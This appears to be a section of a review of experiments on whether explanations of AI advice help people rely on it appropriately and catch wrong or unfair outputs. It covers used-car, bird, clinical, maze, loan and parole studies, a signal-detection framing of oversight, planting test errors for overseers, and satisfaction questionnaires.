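| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
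| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations raised the share of right decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for people who also saw the separate verdicts. The researchers call this share "appropriate reliance" in the traditional sense. The evidence for an effect is fairly weak. The effect was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had registered (p = 0.025), but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, meaning no effect, to 1.33.

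The gain came from people following right advice more often. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The reliance slope (the share of right advice followed minus the share of wrong advice followed) was 0.12 for the group with the least information and 0.13 for the group with the most. People were about equally poor at telling good advice from bad with or without explanations. However, each group received only about 240 wrong recommendations in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points in how many they overrode.

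Whether this reduces harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Per 100 decisions, explanations led people to accept about 3.5 more right recommendations and 0.6 more wrong ones. On those figures, explanations reduce harm unless accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For the separate verdicts, that threshold is only about 2.4 times, because they led people to accept noticeably more wrong recommendations.

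Most of that happened when the two separate verdicts agreed. People who could see the agreement overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who couldn't. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement didn't make a right answer more likely. Seeing the verdicts conflict made no difference. Every group did worse than the model would have done alone.

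Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had already found a similar trade-off between two kinds of error. They asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that identified seven of them correctly. The explanation was a heatmap of important pixels, two similar photographs from the AI's training data, or both.

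| Explanation | Own mistakes corrected after right advice (RAIR) | Right answers kept despite wrong advice (RSR) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Heatmap | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar photographs, with or without heatmaps, corrected more of their own mistakes than people who saw only a heatmap. They also abandoned more right answers than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant, though the analysis was exploratory and each person's scores depended on a handful of cases. None of the explanations improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone.

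In a second task, participants had to guess the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw two photographs of the species it had chosen correctly guessed its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw a comparable heatmap. This is unsurprising, since the photographs more or less gave the answer away, but it shows that people can get better at predicting an AI's answers while getting worse at resisting its mistakes. Testing whether staff understand the AI is therefore a risky substitute for testing their decisions.

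The used-car result is slightly better, because explanations there did not measurably reduce overriding. The type of explanation or the task may account for the difference, or the reduction may have been too small to detect.

### When the AI is biased

Regulators and developers often hope that explanations will expose a biased model so that its user can step in. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues in JAMA, tested this with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes. They assessed two patients without AI to set a baseline, according to HealthDay (2023). They also saw six AI predictions, and chance determined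 whether these came with image-based explanations.

With a standard model and explanations, accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline. With a systematically biased model, it was 11.3 points below, and the explanations did not undo the loss. Yet some of them showed that the model was using irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. So an explanation that reveals a flaw helps only if the reader notices the flaw, sees why it matters and is willing to act on it, perhaps within a minute or two.

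The neurosurgeon and melanoma experiments give no reason to think that visual explanations improve doctors' accuracy much more than the trial suggested. Since 2023, language models have become able to write out reasons in sentences. Clinicians might find these easier to question than a heatmap, but the trial did not test them.

Explanations can also make people suspicious of the wrong cases. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people review an AI's predictions of someone's occupation from a short biography, with explanations showing the features behind each prediction. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features relevant to the job. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, they suspected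 gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

Explanations may do more harm when the highlighted features look relevant to the job. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people then relied on the AI in a way that reinforced errors in line with stereotypes, such as (to invent an example) accepting "nurse" for a woman who is a surgeon. Participants seem to have judged whether the reasons looked fair, which is a poor guide because a model can infer someone's gender from words that look relevant to their work. An organisation that counts overrides as a sign of effective oversight would record more of them when the explanation made the bias obvious, without any gain in accuracy, and fewer when the bias was hidden.

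### Averages across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and both together. The researchers expressed differences in performance in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks.

People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference to either figure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

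Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more than explanations did. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, but when people were better, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Two of the three tasks that one team tested with the same set-up show this contrast. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, a bank may gain more from choosing loan officers who know the applicants' circumstances than from redesigning the explanation.

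The advice to move on from explanations is harder to accept. Explanations had no significant effect on average, but results varied enormously between experiments, so some explanations may have helped while others did harm. Vaccaro and colleagues expect the effect to depend on factors such as the type of AI, but say they had too few studies to detect this. Their search ended in mid-2023, so it covers few explanations by recent language models. The null result is good evidence about the typical explanation in those experiments, but much weaker evidence about the best ones.

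### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People skip checking an AI's answer when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task.

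In one experiment, participants had to pick the real exit out of four in each maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw a highlighted line showing the route to the AI's chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, that line passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people with the line accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The same route written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because it took so much work to follow. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong answers.

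*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turns this into a general theory. It argues that explanations help people and AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A person who can check answers quickly can keep the right ones and spend effort only on the wrong ones, instead of having to trust the AI, ignore it or redo the work.

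People in a pilot solved 83.5% of the mazes alone. With an AI that is right only 80% of the time, they would get about 97% right if they could catch every wrong route and then solve those mazes at their usual rate. An AI could therefore help people even if it is less accurate than they are. On this theory, it also hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, although most researchers in the field try to improve faithfulness.

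Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments and judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were known. They class written reasons for the answers to law school admission questions as not allowing it, yet in a newer experiment some reasons of this kind helped people do better than the AI alone. In that experiment, the third in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 students answered ten such questions with an AI that got six right. Those who saw only its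 answers got 48.5% right. Reasons written by human experts, taken from the earlier study that Fok and Weld had classified, raised this to 55.5%. Reasons written by a language model raised it to 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%.

Here the explanations did help people tell good advice from bad. Students who saw the language model's reasons followed 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for students who saw only the answers. They also corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5%, though this still left more than half uncorrected. This is the most favourable recent result, and it deserves a larger replication. Each group had only 20 students, and nobody answered without AI, so the experiment didn't measure how much students gained over working alone. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, which looks like a copying mistake.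 Still, the differences between the groups are large.

A defender of the theory could reply that readers can check a logical argument, because the question contains everything they need to find a step that fails. In the visual puzzles, by contrast, students had to translate the words back into shapes. This reply is plausible, but it makes verifiability depend on how well someone writes the explanation as well as on the type of task. A fair test would measure in advance how quickly and accurately people can check an answer with each explanation, then see whether that predicts the benefit.

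For lending, the theory is mostly discouraging. No explanation lets a loan officer verify that an applicant will repay, but one can let the officer verify the facts behind the score. For example, it could show that the score depends on a debt that a bank statement proves the applicant has paid off. That would help when the data is wrong, but not when the model predicts wrongly from correct data.

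Past cases with known outcomes may be the next best option. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested explanations for predictions of people's income and occupation. Showing similar cases improved overall performance, but highlighting features did not. These cases were labelled, whereas Casolin and colleagues left the labels off their bird photographs to keep the amount of information equal. This difference could explain why examples helped in Chen and Liao's study but not in Casolin's. A labelled example, such as a similar applicant who repaid a loan, is evidence about the new applicant, while an unlabelled one mainly shows what the AI found similar.

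### From the laboratory to the loan office

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. Experts may know enough to use an explanation that a novice can't, but bad advice can still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows how much harm they would need to prevent.

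The median participant in the used-car experiment finished in 17 minutes, and participants never learned which decisions were right. An officer who uses the same system for a year might learn which explanations accompany its mistakes, but an experiment with 16 cases can't show whether that happens.

The stakes were also low. The car buyers received a fixed £2.50 however well they judged. When Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent, people accepted fewer wrong answers, so real consequences might make people check more carefully than they do in experiments. But a loan officer with a queue of applications also has less time to check each one, which, on the cost-benefit account, would make them check less.

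The AI's error rate was 20% in the mazes, 25% for the cars, 30% for the mammograms in the main test, and at least 40% for the birds, the later puzzles and the law school questions. If the AI in a real office is right 95% of the time, almost anything that makes people follow it more will improve average accuracy, and a serious loss in their ability to catch its errors would barely lower that average.

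Other experiments include no AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a favourable result, but the researchers tested only correct advice. In that test, an explanation that persuaded people to accept all advice would get the best possible score. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications and recommend that later studies include AI errors.

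### AI models as substitute participants

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the participants with AI models. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), a team at JP Morgan gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

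For reliance, they used the study by Chen and colleagues. People in that study predicted incomes best with AI advice and similar cases, next best with no AI, and worst with AI advice and feature scores. Each model made the same kind of prediction under all three conditions. All 14 models had positive correlations, averaging 0.67.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only six ways to order three conditions and half of them give a positive correlation. Four models reproduced the human order exactly, and one had a tie. The other nine scored 0.5, meaning they swapped two neighbouring conditions. "No AI" was in the middle of the human order, so each of the nine was wrong about whether one of the two kinds of help was better or worse than none, which is the first thing a bank would want to know. The test also lacked a condition with AI advice and no explanation, so even a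 perfect score would not show what the explanation adds to the advice.

According to the researchers, a model should rank two explanations correctly if its errors for the two differ by less than the true gap between their effects on people. Similarly, two badly calibrated thermometers can still put two rooms in the right order if their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. In many of the experiments above, the gap was only a few percentage points. Models sometimes rank explanations correctly even when the gap is this small. In a study that used explanations to teach people about blood alcohol levels, the human groups differed by only about two points, and 8 of the 14 models reproduced their order. But in a study of dashboards for healthcare professionals, also with small gaps, two recent Claude models had a correlation of −0.5.

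Running a model more often doesn't solve this. With 100 runs, the models reproduced on average 93.4% of the comparisons they made with all their data. Their rankings were therefore fairly stable, but that doesn't show that they matched people's rankings. More capable models won't necessarily be better substitutes either, because a model that rarely needs help is a poor substitute for an officer who does. In the occupation task, the models were so accurate without advice that they had little to gain from it, and the researchers moved that result to an appendix.

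The researchers present the method as a complement to tests with people, and it seems most useful for choosing what to test. A bank with ten explanation designs could use models to pick three promising ones, then test those on its loan officers and include a comparison group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation.

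## Experiments: whether overseers catch wrong and unfair outputs

An overseer's job is to stop an AI's bad outputs from harming people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also requires oversight to have a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". An overseer who reviews and documents every case fails this standard if the AI still does the same harm.

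Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- *Handover* means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, for example when a bank's model can't score an applicant whose credit history is all abroad.
- *Error detection* means that a person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
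- *Synergy* means that a person overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, up to the point where the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

Most of the relevant experiments are about error detection. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) defines effectiveness at roughly this level, as being able to detect bad outputs and intervene appropriately.

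### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the overseer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a bad output. Overriding a bad output is a *hit*, accepting one is a *miss*, and overriding a good output is a *false alarm*. The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of bad outputs that the overseer overrides, and the *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the share of good outputs they override.

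Two different things determine these rates. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer can tell bad outputs from good ones. *Response bias* is how readily the overseer objects, whatever the output, and it depends on the threshold of evidence that the overseer requires before overriding. The standard formulas are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. An overseer who can't tell good from bad has a sensitivity $d'$ of 0. A higher $c$ means a stricter threshold and fewer overrides.

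Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. An overseer catches 60% of the wrong ones and overrides 5% of the good ones. That makes 120 hits and 490 false alarms, so about 20% of the 610 overrides are warranted. The first two rows of the table show the same overseer, with the same $d'$ of 1.9, using a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Good outputs overridden | Overrides that are warranted |
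|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 33% | 1% | 67 | 98 | 41% |
| Looser threshold | 85% | 20% | 171 | 1,960 | 8% |
| Original example | 60% | 5% | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| Overriding at random | 6.1% | 6.1% | 12 | 598 | 2% |

Whether the original overseer reduces harm depends on what an override does. If it sends the case to a second reviewer who is always right, errors fall from 200 to 80, but 490 of the reviews are unnecessary. If the outputs are yes-or-no decisions and an override reverses them, each false alarm creates a new error, and the total rises from 200 to 570. In this case, the overseer is fairly good at detecting errors but fails badly at synergy, and it reduces harm only if an error by the AI is more than about four times as harmful as a wrongful override.

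An explanation can change the threshold, the sensitivity or both. In the used-car experiment, explanations mainly made the threshold stricter, so people overrode less advice overall. Their sensitivity stayed at about 0.3, which is very low.

### The ambiguity of override rates

In the example, the overseer overrides 6.1% of outputs and catches 120 errors. Someone who overrode 6.1% of outputs at random would catch about 12. An organisation therefore can't infer from the override rate alone that its staff are exercising judgement.

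The override rate also rises only slightly when the AI gets worse. If the number of wrong outputs doubled to 400 and the overseer's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a manager would see overrides rise only from 610 (6.1%) to 720 (7.2%), while uncaught errors doubled from 80 to 160.

Checking whether each override was warranted helps, but it doesn't count the wrong outputs that the overseer accepted. In the original example, the overseer accepted 9,390 outputs, of which 80 were wrong. A random audit of 1,000 accepted outputs would find only eight or nine of those 80. Estimating the hit rate therefore requires auditing accepted outputs, but the estimate will be rough unless the audit is very large.

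### Do professionals resist a biased AI?

The largest experiment on discrimination comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 bankers and human resources staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job.

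The applicants were 528 real people who had completed two tasks beforehand. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received 100 units of experimental money, which the researchers tripled, and chose how much to return. The researchers paid the "employers" according to how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, and the "lenders" according to how much a chosen applicant had returned, so each choice had a definite value.

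About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that didn't use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic. In one sample screen, "Male" had two plus signs and "Female" had two minus signs. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

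The professionals hardly followed either AI, and were no more likely to follow the fair one than the biased one. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the AI. Even so, the generic AI made them less likely to choose Italians.

To measure discrimination, Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed the chance of selection when the other characteristics on the screen were equal. Without AI, professionals slightly favoured women, who had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a comparable man. According to the conference paper, this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), repeats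 this in its summary. In its detailed analysis, however, both AIs reduced the preference for women, and the preference reversed among male professionals using the generic AI. The gender result is therefore less secure than the effect on Italians.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the research group's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that, but it doesn't establish what explanations contributed, because everyone who saw an AI's recommendation also saw the grades behind it. It does show that displaying a bias on the screen with a warning was not enough to make people reject it. The clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues also failed to recover from a biased model when they saw explanations, but they had to work out the flaw from images, while the bankers could read it in a table.

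One reason may be that nobody had asked the overseers to prevent discrimination. They earned more by choosing productive or trustworthy applicants, and would have earned the most by following the generic AI.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: amount returned by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: if the lender had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
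| Hiring: sums solved by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: if the employer had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The researchers trained the AIs on the same 528 applicants and held none back for a final test, so these figures probably exaggerate how much people could have gained. Still, the payment scheme rewarded accuracy without penalizing unfairness, which is a realistic problem. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

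Faas and colleagues take four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, self-control and the right intentions. The professionals had the power to choose either applicant and could see how the AI graded gender. If they lacked the right intentions, a better explanation would not have helped much. A new experiment could test this by telling half the participants that their task is to prevent discrimination, and separately varying whether participants see the grades for each characteristic.

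Some people follow a biased AI much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper about bias in language models, describes an experiment in which people chose equally across groups without AI but chose the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time. That figure is an upper limit rather than a typical rate, but the contrast with 55% still suggests that the harm depends heavily on the task and on how the AI presents its recommendation. Professionals who mostly ignore an AI limit the damage from a biased one, but they also lose most of the benefit of a fair one. In the European study, professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about as much with the fair AI as without any AI.

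### A parole experiment with invented explanations

A smaller experiment did vary whether people saw explanations of bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. Half were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Everyone made decisions without AI help, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The chart showed which group the bias favoured, how large it was and how much each feature contributed to it.

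The AI was simulated. Its recommendations were right half the time, and a random number generator supplied the biases in the charts. The charts could therefore make people more careful about ethnicity without helping them identify which recommendations were wrong.

The researchers measured unfairness as the absolute gap in a participant's performance between two groups of candidates. A participant who judged 75% of white candidates and 50% of Black candidates correctly had a gap of 25 points, as did one with the reverse result. Gaps in accuracy and most of the other gaps they measured fell substantially across the three conditions, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Agreement with the AI barely changed, from 58.9% without the charts to 56.6% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

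The falling gaps are less convincing than they look, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and chance tends to produce larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who has a 60% chance of judging each candidate correctly, regardless of ethnicity, will still usually do better on one group than the other.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap between ethnic groups | Gap expected from chance alone |
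|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
| With AI and charts | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

The last column assumes that each decision independently has a 60% chance of being right. The observed gaps are no larger than luck would produce, so the results don't establish that participants were biased or that the charts made them fairer. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. They could settle the question by recalculating the gaps from eight randomly chosen decisions per person in each condition, with the same mix of candidates.

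The charts also made the system harder to use, lowering its usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. That would be acceptable if they really reduced unfairness, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people overrode more often, but no more accurately, when an explanation highlighted gender. That finding is a better guide to what such a chart might do. It could make people more willing to override in some cases without making them better at telling which outputs are wrong.

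### Planting errors that somebody knows about

To measure how often its overseers catch wrong outputs, an organisation has to know which outputs are wrong. Airports solved a similar problem in baggage screening by using X-ray software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, a message reveals that the threat was fictional, and the screener checks the real image again. If the screener lets the bag through, the software records a miss. A bank could do the same by adding fictional applications with known errors to its officers' work.

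Planting errors gives a much more precise estimate of an overseer's hit rate than waiting for real ones. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a full audit of 1,000 outputs finds about 20 errors. An overseer who caught 12 of them would have a hit rate of 60%, give or take about 21 percentage points. With 200 planted errors, the margin would be about 7 points. The test also needs correct outputs to measure the false-alarm rate, because an overseer who overrode everything would catch every error.

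Most experiments contain far more errors than real work does, which affects the share of errors people catch. Screeners miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Signal detection theory offers one explanation. When bad outputs are rare, most outputs that look suspicious are fine, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before objecting. For the overseer with a sensitivity of 1.9, the threshold that minimizes the total number of missed errors and mistaken objections catches 83% of errors when half of the outputs are wrong, but only 14% when 2% are wrong.

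People can behave in a similar way without doing this calculation. Someone who has found no errors for weeks may come to expect none and look less carefully. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight often involves long periods of passive monitoring, and that people are poor at staying vigilant. An experiment in which a quarter or half of the advice is wrong will therefore probably overestimate how many errors staff will catch when the AI is nearly always right.

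Planted tests can create the same distortion. In the example, adding 200 planted errors to the 10,000 outputs doubles the number of wrong ones. Using the best threshold for the new error rate, the overseer above would catch 23% of errors instead of 14%. The test would therefore overstate how well staff normally perform. Staff would also catch more real errors while the test lasted, so planting errors can improve oversight as well as measure it. To estimate ordinary performance, the bank would have to plant fewer errors and spread them over a longer period.

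The tests also take time away from real cases. At five minutes each, 200 fictional applications take nearly 17 hours, and overseers are often short of time already. Faas and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. If overseers in a real office work this way, the test should include planted errors in easy cases as well as borderline ones, so that it also covers errors overseers don't look for.

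Staff may learn to recognise the test cases, which might list odd employers, repeat the same few mistakes or arrive at the same time each week. An overseer could then catch every planted error but few real ones. A bank can check for this by comparing the share of planted errors that staff caught with the share they caught of the real errors found in later audits. If staff caught 90% of the planted errors and 50% of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy or too recognisable. Even well-disguised tests cover only the types of error that their designers thought of.

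Safety also limits which cases an organisation can plant. Changing a real applicant's recommendation to see whether an officer notices would harm the applicant whenever the officer missed the change. Planted cases should be fictional or copied from closed files, and the bank needs to give them a hidden label so its systems can stop them before a letter is sent or money is paid. The label should also keep them out of the bank's statistics and the data it uses to retrain the model. Hospitals have to be especially careful, because a fictional scan in a real patient's record could mislead the next doctor even if the reviewer caught the error.

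### Why unfairness is harder to score

Planting wrong outputs works when someone can identify an individual output as wrong, but unfairness often appears only as a pattern across outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which an AI selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which the AI's provider might treat as a sign of unfairness. But if ten women and ten men apply, three women and four men get an interview. If the employer picked seven of the twenty at random, three or fewer would be women half the time.

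Chance alone would almost never produce a gap as large as 300 interviews for 1,000 women and 400 for 1,000 men. Matching the men's rate would take another 100 interviews for women, but the totals don't show which 100 of the 700 rejected women should get them. An overseer who reviews these women one at a time might find every rejection defensible. No single output is clearly the error, so there are no correct detections to count.

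People also disagree about which standard of fairness to use. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates, so selecting 30% of the women and 40% of the men fails it. *Equality of opportunity* requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. If 300 of the women and 400 of the men were qualified and the AI selected exactly those people, it would meet this standard. An overseer who then raised the women's selection rate to 40% would be credited with a success under demographic parity, but with 100 false alarms under equality of opportunity. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the choice of standard may be left to the discretion of the overseer or a supervisor.

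For these reasons, Gaube and colleagues assign group fairness monitoring to a different layer of oversight, where staff examine combined results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained. A loan officer who sees one application at a time lacks the information to judge group fairness, however good each explanation is.

Paired test cases offer a partial solution. A bank can write fictional applications in two versions that differ only in the applicant's sex, and assign each version to a randomly chosen officer. Daish and colleagues built their parole profiles in a similar way, by copying each criminal history across both sexes and two ethnic groups. The bank can then compare the gap in the AI's recommendations with the gap in the officers' final decisions:

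$$\text{unfairness removed} = |\text{gap in AI recommendations}| - |\text{gap in final decisions}|$$

If the AI recommends approving 60% of the male versions and 50% of the female ones, and officers finally approve 58% and 51%, oversight has reduced the gap from 10 points to 7. A negative reduction would mean that the officers had widened the gap. Running the test with and without explanations would show whether the explanations help.

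Such tests need many decisions. With 1,000 applications in each version, the margin of error on the final gap would be about 4 points if the decisions were independent, which is too wide to distinguish 7 points from 10. Gaudeul and colleagues used 5,520 choices by professionals working without AI to estimate the slight preference for women. A bank could therefore measure whether its officers as a group make the AI's decisions fairer, but it would rarely have enough cases to measure this for an individual officer.

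## Questionnaires and self-assessment scores

Many researchers ask people how clear, useful or trustworthy they found an explanation, because a questionnaire takes a few minutes, while testing overseers properly takes hundreds or thousands of decisions with known answers. The responses are good evidence of how people perceived the explanation, but weak evidence of whether it improved anyone's decisions.

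### What people rate

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI. Its satisfaction scale has eight statements, each rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), so totals range from 8 to 40. A loan officer, for example, would rate whether the explanation is understandable, satisfying, detailed enough and complete, whether it helps them use the tool and meet their goals, and whether it shows how accurate the tool is and when to trust it.

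The evidence behind the scale is modest. At a meeting of researchers in the field, 35 people judged which statements were worth including. Eight volunteers then rated good explanations of things like cruise control, along with deliberately bad ones that were sparse and partly wrong. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The published scale stops at 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. At best, this shows that people can tell a decent explanation from an obviously poor one, which is an easier test than a fluent explanation of a wrong decision.

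The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), cautions that people may feel satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. Its seven-statement scale omits the earlier version's statement about judging when to trust the tool, which came closest to measuring calibrated reliance.

Hoffman and colleagues also recommend an eight-item trust scale, adapted mostly from older scales. One statement is that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time. If an AI is wrong in a fifth of cases, an officer who strongly agrees is mistaken, so a higher total isn't always better. Hoffman and colleagues recognise that mistrust can be justified and suggest measuring trust repeatedly as people gain experience with the tool. Another statement, "I am wary of the [tool]", is scored in the same direction as the others on the published form, so anyone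 who adds up the ratings has to reverse that one first.

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted a popular usability questionnaire into the ten-item System Causability Scale. Users rate, for example, whether they understood the explanations in the context of their work, could change the level of detail, and found no inconsistencies. With $r_i$ for the rating of statement $i$ from 1 to 5, the score is

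$$\text{SCS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i$$

In the published example, a doctor rated a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. The ratings add up to 43, which gives a score of 0.86. This score is easy to misread because the lowest possible score is 0.2 and neutral answers throughout give 0.6. All ten statements favour the system, so people who tend to agree with statements will push the score up. None of the statements is about whether the tool's output was right.

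Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the steps between ratings may not be equal, but adding the ratings treats them as equal. Adding also gives the same score, 0.6, to ten neutral ratings and to a mixture of five 5s and five 1s. Only the second pattern points to serious faults that somebody could fix, so it is better to report the answers to each statement.

The scale also has no natural pass mark. Hoffman and colleagues compare two surgeons who each succeed in 90% of operations, a rate that would be miraculous for a spinal surgeon but worrying for one who treats carpal tunnel syndrome. What score counts as good enough is a policy decision.

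Testing people makes more sense than asking them whether they understand an AI. Both papers by this group suggest having users predict what the AI will do, or describe how it works in their own words. But even a test of people's understanding doesn't show how well they will perform. *Measures for explainable AI* cites research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or wrong understanding of it. Conversely, in the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, example photographs helped people predict the AI's answers but not resist its mistakes.

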